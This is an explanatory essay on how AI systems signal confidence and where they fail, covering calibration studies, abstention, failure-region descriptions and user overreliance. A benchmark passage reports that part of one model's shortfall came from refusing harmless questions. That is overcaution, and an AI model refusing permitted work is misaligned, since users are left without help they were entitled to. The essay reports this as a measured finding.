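Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a probability. The AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The confidence that the models had stated in words had an AUC of 0.702, so token probabilities did worse than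 stated confidence with the first prompt and better with the second.

Companies often withhold token probabilities for their leading models, so outsiders have to ask those models how confident they are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and mostly underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. The researchers checked these stated chances against official life tables. When a guess had to be within a year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%.

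More recent models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 commercial models by the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models scored worse than guessing.

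Sánchez tested six models on 41 financial questions, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for nearly every answer, averaging about 98%, and was right on about 82% of those. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. When it had only the relevant documents, its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, those answers averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 88.9% of the time. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, which would exaggerate overconfidence.

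Working through a problem can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 34.1 points before it solved them to 47.2 afterwards, while its AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. A longer reasoning trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the final confidence score deserves more weight.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. If six of eight match, the score is 75%. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues compared this score with the confidence stated by three medium-sized open models. They also averaged the two scores.

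| AUC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining the two scores worked better with two answers than using either score alone with eight, probably because the scores fail in different ways. Agreement between answers doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time, and each extra answer takes as much computation as the first.

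### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A good internal confidence score doesn't help readers who see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information about confidence fails to reach readers. They asked 301 people to estimate how likely each of 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was to be right. The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants never saw.

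In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than chance, while the models' probabilities reached about 0.75 to 0.78. For the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, readers' estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' probabilities, mainly because they were too high.

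Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so even someone with an accurate view of its usual performance would have expected too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

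In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. The researchers varied this wording regardless of how confident the model was, and also varied the length, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words.

People's estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, with moderate evidence of no real difference.

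Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, using only the ratings for which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for token probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

| | Model's own confidence: ECE | AUC | Readers, ordinary explanations: ECE | AUC | Readers, matched wording: ECE | AUC |
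|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 0.751 | 26.4 | 0.589 | 15.0 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 0.746 | 29.1 | 0.602 | 22.5 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 14.1 | 0.781 | 16.5 | 0.593 | 11.1 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on these same ratings, so the table probably overstates the improvement. But for GPT-3.5, the average results over all the cut-offs they tried (an error of 20.3 points and an AUC of 0.649) were still better than those with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people used rewritten versions of the ordinary explanations and gave similar results.

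No participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might rely on such wording more once they learned that it reflected the system's confidence, or they might stop noticing it.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate with matched wording, even though their estimates were better. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to give a better one. Outside the experiment, wording that signals doubt could still prompt someone to ask an expert.

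The wording could also lead the model to invent a reason for being unsure. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When told to explain why it was unsure, the model wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they have stuck together. A phrase such as "I am not sure" can therefore reflect a real measurement of confidence even when the reason that follows is made up.

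### Labels that point the wrong way

People respond to stated confidence, so an inaccurate confidence score can do as much harm as an accurate one prevents. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence, but had no explanation.

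The researchers called eight labels calibrated, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven were miscalibrated, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five labels were medium. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels, a gain that could be due to chance.

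With miscalibrated labels, people more often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also more often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. Fregosi and colleagues measured the second error with an index that is above 1 when people keep their wrong answer more often than they correct it. The index was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones.

"Calibrated" means something stronger here than usual. Under the ordinary definition, if "high" stands for 80%, one in five answers with that label should be wrong. In this experiment, the calibrated labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the miscalibrated labels reversed the order. The 20 points therefore represent the benefit of an ideal score, which no current model provides. The experiment also had no group without labels, and the two kinds of label accompanied different puzzles, which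 may not have been equally hard.

Participants hardly noticed which labels were helping them. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of advice at 2.21 with calibrated labels and 2.09 with miscalibrated ones. The gap was much larger between advice labeled high confidence, which they rated at 2.48, and advice labeled low confidence, which they rated at 1.87. A provider that relied on user ratings might therefore learn to state high confidence more often without making its labels more accurate.

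### Adding an explanation to a score

Scores and explanations may help with different things. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025), 112 people predicted from census profiles whether each person earned more than $100,000 a year. They first guessed, then saw a model's prediction and made a final decision. They had 12 practice cases with feedback and 16 test cases, on which the model was right 75% of the time.

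One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw the probability the model assigned to it. A third saw the probability and the model's success rate for each income class. The fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts showing how much each feature mattered, both for the person in question and on average.

All three groups that saw the model's probability significantly outperformed the model, but the group that saw only its prediction did not. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In three of the four groups, the model's help significantly improved accuracy when participants were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was significant only in the group with explanations. Papantonis and Belle suggest that a confident prediction together with an explanation may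 have encouraged mild overreliance.

The explanations did help people understand how the model worked. In the group that saw them, 64.3% correctly identified the feature that had most influenced a particular prediction, compared with nobody in the other groups. This group was also better at predicting the model's output for a new person, but no better at recognising its mistakes.

People can also ignore a confidence score. Participants' own confidence had about three times the effect of the model's confidence on how much they said they relied on the model. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people judged loan applications and ranked the applicant's details as mattering most to them, explanations second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. High AI confidence nevertheless made them rely on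 the system significantly more, so people may underestimate how much a score influences them.

### Error bars on a feature explanation

All these scores apply to the answer, but an explanation can be uncertain too. For example, two runs of SHAP can highlight different features for the same loan applicant. Papantonis and Belle mention work by Chiaburu and colleagues that treats the explanation method as a source of uncertainty, and a proposal by Salvi and colleagues to show users how uncertain an explanation is.

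Because SHAP scores are averages over random samples, ordinary sampling statistics can provide error bars. A program can add the applicant's features one at a time in n random orders and record how much the prediction changes when a feature such as income joins. If those changes have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the feature's score is roughly

average change ± 1.96 × s/√n

Suppose that over 100 random orders, income raises the predicted chance of repayment by 6 percentage points on average and savings by 4, each with a standard deviation of 15. The intervals run from about 3 to 9 points for income and from 1 to 7 for savings. A chart without error bars would show income as the more important feature, but 100 orders are too few to establish that. With 1,600 orders, the intervals would shrink to about 5.3–6.7 and 3.3–4.7, and we could be fairly confident in the ranking.

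These bars cover only the error from using a limited number of random orders. They would be just as narrow for a model that a provider had manipulated to fool SHAP, since taking more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading score. They also don't cover the choice of SHAP over another method. A written rationale has no equivalent formula. A developer could generate several rationales and check whether they give the same reasons, but the model might repeat a reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

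It is also unclear whether readers would use such error bars, because Steyvers, Fregosi, Papantonis and their colleagues all reported uncertainty about the answer, not the explanation.

### Competence on a kind of problem

A model can also misjudge its ability to solve a whole class of problems. In August 2026, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% of solving each one, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

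Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, and the model's scores still helped to rank the problems by how likely it was to solve them. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, but this is a rough estimate because there were so few successes. Khaitan and colleagues found that high scores often rested on a plausible first step that fell short of a full proof. A reader who saw only a description of that step might well have been overconfident too.

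Developers can correct a confidence score by comparing it with past results, but the correction may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for a score that averages a model's stated confidence over repeated answers. The score's calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of data and 30.5 on unfamiliar kinds. Training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but the score was still less reliable on unfamiliar data, where users would probably need it most.

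A track record for the relevant kind of case can supplement the score, but it has to measure the right thing. Papantonis and Belle showed their third group a success rate that was the model's *recall*, the share of people in an income class whom the model correctly places there. They interpret it instead as the share of the model's predictions that are right. Suppose 100 of 400 people have high incomes, and a model predicts a high income for 50 people, 45 of them correctly. Its recall for high earners is 45%, but 90% of its high-income predictions are right.

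A reader who confuses the two will reject good advice. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a high income, 41% of those who saw the recall figures switched their answers to match, compared with 57% of those who saw only the probability. Across all cases where people switched, those who saw the recall figures were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 67.2% for those who saw only the probability. The groups were small, so this doesn't establish that the recall figures did harm. Still, a developer would do better to show how often predictions of each kind are right.

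### Declining to answer

A system could also withhold its least certain answers, which researchers call *abstention*. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0, a system should decline when its chance of being right is below

c / (1 + c)

When a mistake costs nine times as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 90%.

Sánchez's figures suggest how such a rule would work. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, Claude Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a usable confidence score, and about 80.5% were right. If it had declined to answer whenever its stated confidence was below 90%, it would have given 81 answers, 88.9% of them right. It would have withheld 14 wrong answers, but also 23 right ones.

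The same rule would hardly have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results. It would have withheld five of 123 answers, and accuracy would have risen from 78.9% on all the answers to 81.4% on the rest. Lowering all the model's scores by 17 points would make them roughly calibrated, but would not show which answers were wrong. Abstention, like a displayed score, requires good discrimination, and it also requires good calibration if the developer uses the formula to set the threshold.

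Handing the withheld cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person does better on them than the system. Fable 5 was right on 62% of the 37 answers it would have withheld. A person who got 80% of those cases right would raise accuracy over all 118 cases to about 86%, but one who got 50% right would lower it to about 77%. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did worse than the model when they departed from its answers, so they would have been a poor choice. A specialist might be a good choice, but would take time and money.

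An AI system that declines to answer can't sway the reader with a wrong answer. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, brief AI answers almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know. A low confidence score next to those answers might have helped, but people could have ignored it. Declining to answer is harder to ignore, though a system that declines too often may lose its users.

Models don't yet decline reliably. None of the six in Sánchez's test did so, but the format required an answer and gave no credit for declining. Overall, on the questions with irrelevant documents, the models stated confidence of 80% or more in 72% of their wrong answers, or in about half after a provisional correction of the grading. *AbstentionBench*, an earlier study cited in the *ConfidenceBench* paper, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.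 But ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models tended to state only 25% confidence, the level of a pure guess, on questions they had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Some models can therefore signal that they are guessing, and a developer could use that signal to trigger a refusal.

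## Describing where a system fails

A confidence score applies to one answer at a time. A developer who has tested a system on many cases can also tell users in advance which kinds of case it tends to get wrong. A *failure region* is a describable set of inputs on which a system errs much more often than its average suggests. Suppose a program reads the total from scanned receipts, and its developer tests it on 1,000 of them:

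| | Receipts | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 900 | 18 | 98% |
| Handwritten | 100 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Handwritten receipts make up a tenth of the cases but account for 64% of the errors. A shopkeeper who judges a handwritten receipt by the system's overall accuracy will be 27 percentage points too confident, even though that figure is correct.

Knowing about the region also lets her check receipts more efficiently. If she reads receipts with 90% accuracy, taking over the 100 handwritten ones reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 28. Taking over 100 receipts at random would instead raise the total to 55, because she would replace about five of the program's errors with ten of her own.

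The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. A customer whose receipts are 40% handwritten would get only 86% accuracy (0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 68%). The separate figures would still be right for that customer, as long as the handwriting was about as hard to read.

### Finding a failure region

The simplest way to find failure regions is to choose groups in advance, such as languages or levels of image quality, and measure accuracy in each. This works only for groups that somebody thinks of testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) lists tools that widen the search. Slice Finder automatically looks for subsets of the data on which a model does badly, and Deblinder collects failure reports from crowds of people. In *metamorphic testing*, developers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and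 check whether it does.

Another method is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. It was right 80% of the time on new cases.
2. They went back to the training data and replaced each person's income with a label for whether the forest's prediction had been right.
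3. They balanced the data so that half the predictions were right and half wrong.
4. They trained a single decision tree to predict the new label. Each end point of the tree is a group of similar people, for whom the researchers could calculate the forest's accuracy.

The tree had 517 nodes, which makes 259 groups if every split has two branches, far too many to describe to a user. It also predicted only 66% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. One likely reason is that the forest was right about 90% of the people in its own training data, so its mistakes there may differ from its mistakes on new people.

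Photographs and free text have no ready-made features for splitting the data. Developers can instead convert each input into a series of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar numbers, and search for groups of similar inputs with many errors. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds such groups and teaches people about them with examples. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues had a language model describe each group by contrasting cases inside it with cases outside, and people learned the resulting rules before they started work. The training made teams of people and AI more accurate in experiments on object detection and question answering.

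A description of where a system fails is useful only if readers can recognise the cases it covers. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are simple, cover common or serious failures, and suggest what to do about them. For example, the developers of an email filter might tell users that it wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. Users would then know to check their spam folder for marketing emails, which they couldn't learn from a warning that "accuracy may vary".

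Any wide search will also find apparent weak spots that are due to chance. Suppose a system is 95% accurate on every kind of case, and its developer examines 200 groups of 20 cases each. The chance that a group contains at least four errors is about 1.6%, so the system will score 80% or lower on about three groups by luck. The developer therefore needs to settle on the description before testing it on new cases. People who haven't seen the system's answers should decide which of these cases fit the description, since otherwise they might count a case as "unusual" because the system got it wrong. If 100 new handwritten receipts again produced 32 errors, the developer could be fairly sure that the true error rate on such receipts was between 23% and 41%, well above the 5% average.

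### Typical examples and criticisms

Developers can also show a region through examples, but the most typical examples leave out the unusual cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed adding *criticisms*, which are examples of what the typical ones fail to represent. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, starts with a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two items are. It chooses m typical examples, or *prototypes*, whose mix resembles the n items in the whole dataset as closely as possible. It then gives every item x a score:

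f(x) = average similarity of x to all n items − average similarity of x to the m prototypes

A score far above zero means that the prototypes under-represent items like x, and a score far below zero means that they over-represent them. The algorithm picks criticisms with scores far from zero, and an extra term in the formula favours criticisms that differ from one another. At both stages, it repeatedly adds the single item that most improves the result.

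For example, a collection might contain 60 photographs of dogs running, 30 of dogs sitting and 10 of dogs in costumes. Let similarity be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With three prototypes, the best choice is two running dogs and one sitting dog. The scores are then

running: 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07

sitting: 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03

costume: 0.10 − 0 = 0.10

The first criticism is therefore a dog in a costume. When Kim and colleagues ran the algorithm on real photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms also included dogs in costumes.

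In a pilot study, four men sorted animal photographs into six groups, such as red fox and kit fox, after seeing examples of each.

| Examples shown | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Seeing all the images was no better than seeing a few random ones, which supports selecting examples. The advantage of adding criticisms is much less certain. Jitkrittum's slides on the paper (2017) list the tiny number of participants among the open questions, and accuracy with prototypes alone had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

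The pilot also tested whether people understood groups of photographs, not whether they could judge an AI system. A criticism is an unusual item, and a system may handle unusual items well. To describe failures, a developer could apply the same algorithm separately to the system's right and wrong answers and show typical and unusual examples of each. This would be fairer than showing successes chosen by the provider, but the pilot did not test it.

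### Simple and consistent errors

Some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between inputs a system gets right and inputs it gets wrong the *error boundary*. A boundary is *parsimonious* if it takes few conditions to describe. A medical program that fails for young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails for old patients with high blood pressure. A boundary is *stochastic* if it separates right from wrong answers imperfectly, as when the program fails for only 90% of young patients with low blood pressure.

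The researchers tested these properties in an online game with 25 workers in each condition. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin said whether each was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but no money. Nothing about the objects revealed which were defective, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice pays when

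4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter. Workers scored higher when one pair of features described all the errors than when it took two pairs, and lower when the objects had more features.

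Workers gradually learned the best choice when Marvin erred only inside the region, even if it got some cases there right. But when it erred on 85% of cases inside the region and 15% outside, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting advice outside the region now earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when all the errors were inside, so workers had less reason to learn. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

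By these standards, the receipt program's region is simple but inconsistent. A shopkeeper who rejected the program's reading of every handwritten receipt would discard 68 right answers to avoid 32 wrong ones. She needs the accuracy figure as well as the description, and a way to check individual receipts.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. They also cite earlier work in which people performed worse after a system was updated to a more accurate version, because the new version made mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. An update can also make a written description of failures outdated. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

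### Teaching people the weak spots

Marvin's workers learned from feedback after every decision, which most users of AI systems never get. Cabrera and colleagues instead told people where the system was weak. Their 225 participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help plus descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Everyone judged 30 cases, including ten from two types of case on which the AI did much worse than usual. The descriptions appeared beside those ten and stated the AI's accuracy on that type of case.

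The descriptions could make people more accurate in two ways. People corrected some of the AI's errors in cases with a description, and they tended to rely on the AI more in cases without one. The benefits varied between tasks. A warning adds little if the error is already obvious, and someone who knows that the AI has probably misidentified a bird may still be unable to name the right species. The descriptions did not significantly affect how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

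A third of the cases in this experiment came from known weak spots, a much larger share than users would normally see. The descriptions also covered the AI's main failures, so it was useful that people relied more on the AI in the other cases. That extra reliance could do harm if those cases included failures the developer hadn't found.

Behzad and colleagues tested what happens when this information is sometimes misleading. Their 272 participants, in five groups of about 50, judged whether people earned more than $80,000. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 test cases. One group saw the AI's accuracy on similar people, calculated from the tree of mistakes, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. The figure for similar people gave a useful warning on four of the eight errors, where it was below 80%, but was misleadingly above 80% on the other four.

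| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the accuracy on similar people were less likely to accept an error when that accuracy was low, and more likely to accept one when it wasn't. A confidence score had the same two effects. The researchers suggest that accuracy on similar people led to slightly better judgment about when to trust the AI, but the difference from the confidence score was not statistically significant, and the confidence group got slightly more cases right. These results only weakly support building a separate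 tree of mistakes when a confidence score is available, though a developer could use the tree to find regions worth describing in words.

Short lessons have had mixed results. *To Err Is AI!*, by Gaole He and colleagues, cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief session about how a model's accuracy can differ between kinds of data reduced overreliance on unfamiliar data. In their own experiment, Gaole He and colleagues had 234 people critically evaluate an AI's performance as if they were debugging it. The researchers hoped this would make people's reliance on the AI more appropriate, but it did not.

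### When disclosure reassures

Admitting a system's weaknesses can also make it seem more trustworthy than it is. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve that trust.

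This is a serious objection to the idea that providers can prevent overconfidence by being open about failures. The explanation was partly useful, because students without it had become too suspicious of reliable aids. But it also restored trust in unreliable ones. Being told why a system makes errors can make its past mistakes seem excusable without helping anyone recognise the next one. Telling the shopkeeper that "the program has trouble with unclear writing" might reassure her in this way, but she would still have to guess which receipts count as unclear and how often the program misreads them.

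A simple calculation separates informing from reassuring. If the shopkeeper already believes that the program is 95% accurate, the news about handwriting should raise her confidence in printed receipts to 98% and lower it to 68% for handwritten ones. Weighted by the number of receipts, her average confidence should stay the same:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

If a user is told where a system fails and becomes more confident in it both inside and outside that region, the disclosure has made her overconfident. Researchers can check for this by asking people how confident they are about both kinds of cases before and after the disclosure.

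Even a precise description can do harm if it covers too few of the errors. Suppose the shopkeeper accepts 80% of all wrong readings before she hears about the handwriting problem. Afterwards she accepts only 40% of the wrong handwritten readings but 90% of the wrong printed ones, because she now thinks printed receipts are safe. The number of errors she accepts falls:

before: 0.8 × 50 = 40

after: 0.4 × 32 + 0.9 × 18 = 29

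Suppose the developer had found a smaller region with eight of the 50 errors. With the same change in behaviour, she would accept 0.4 × 8 + 0.9 × 42 = 41 errors, one more than if the developer had told her nothing. At these rates, a description reduces accepted errors only if it covers more than a fifth of them. The rates are invented, but the trade-off is real, because Behzad and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour in both of these directions.

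A provider could exploit this effect by admitting a minor weakness and staying silent about a major one. Even an honest provider can describe only the failures it has found, so users need to know how widely it searched. If it tested 30 cases of some kind and found no errors, the true error rate for such cases could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 cases and no errors, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%.

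### Failures without a neat description

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested how well average scores reflect the reliability of leading models on easy questions. The researchers wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four, with tasks such as counting mugs in a photograph and following simple formatting rules. Within a family, they changed details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the task equally hard. They gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models.

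The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four prompts. A single mistake therefore has a large effect. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its stricter score is only 5/15, or 33%.

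| | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, which requires all 16 tries to be right. Models with similar single-try scores can be far apart on the stricter one. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on all 16. About 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall come from refusals to answer harmless questions.

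If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly over all its answers, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its mistakes cluster on particular prompts, but these clusters are hard to describe. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three every time. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three produced only 11 in total. The developer of such a model couldn't honestly tell users that it fails at that kind of puzzle, because it fails at only one version, for reasons nobody has identified.

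Failures do follow some broader patterns. Visual errors, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2's stricter score was 83.3% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks but 62.4% for vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models that work with images. A warning to check anything that depends on counting objects in a picture would therefore be useful, though it would miss many individual failures.

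Users are unlikely to guess this pattern from their own experience. People in the study were least accurate at mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and most accurate at vision (84%), while the models scored 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83% on vision. The two groups answered different sets of prompts, so only the order of the tasks is comparable, but that order is the reverse of what a user would expect if AI had trouble with the same tasks as people. Someone who checks a chatbot's sums but trusts its reading of a photograph may be checking the answers that are less likely to be wrong.

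These figures don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and most tasks don't require 16 correct answers in a row. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original prompts right. The stricter score matters most to a company that plans to run the same task thousands of times without anyone checking the results.

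### Documentation and law

Official guidance on AI already calls for information about where systems fail. NIST, the US standards agency, included *knowledge limits* among its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. It should identify cases outside these limits and decline to answer. The principle is voluntary, and it is hard to follow for failures like those in the spatial puzzles, where neither the model nor its developer can detect the limit in advance.

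The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must give organisations using these systems instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people. Providers must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

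Requiring a provider to disclose the known circumstances in which its system fails does not by itself ensure that the provider looks hard for unknown ones. Being aware of automation bias may not help much either, because the students in Skitka's study followed a faulty aid even after researchers told them it could be wrong.

System cards usually give average test scores and some known weaknesses. They could also give a score for repeated tries and separate results for different kinds of task. For each weakness, a card could state how often the system fails and how a user can recognise those cases. It could also list the groups of cases the developer tested and the number of cases in each, so that readers don't mistake an untested group for one without failures.

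## Counter-arguments and the effort of checking

A reader who knows where a system tends to fail still has to check its answers there, which takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this effort explains much of the overreliance on AI. On their account, people who accept a wrong answer have often judged, without much conscious thought, that checking it wasn't worth the effort.

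A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is right with probability p, and a check would find and correct an error with probability d. If a right answer is worth V to the reader, checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × V > cost of checking

If an answer is 80% likely to be right, checking always finds the right answer, and a right answer earns 50 cents, then checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent. An explanation can encourage people to check by making checking easier or more likely to succeed, but it can also discourage them. If a fluent rationale convinces a reader that the answer is 95% likely to be right, the reader will value the 10-cent check at only 2.5 cents. Overconfidence therefore gives readers less reason to look for evidence that would correct it.

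### Finding the way out of a maze

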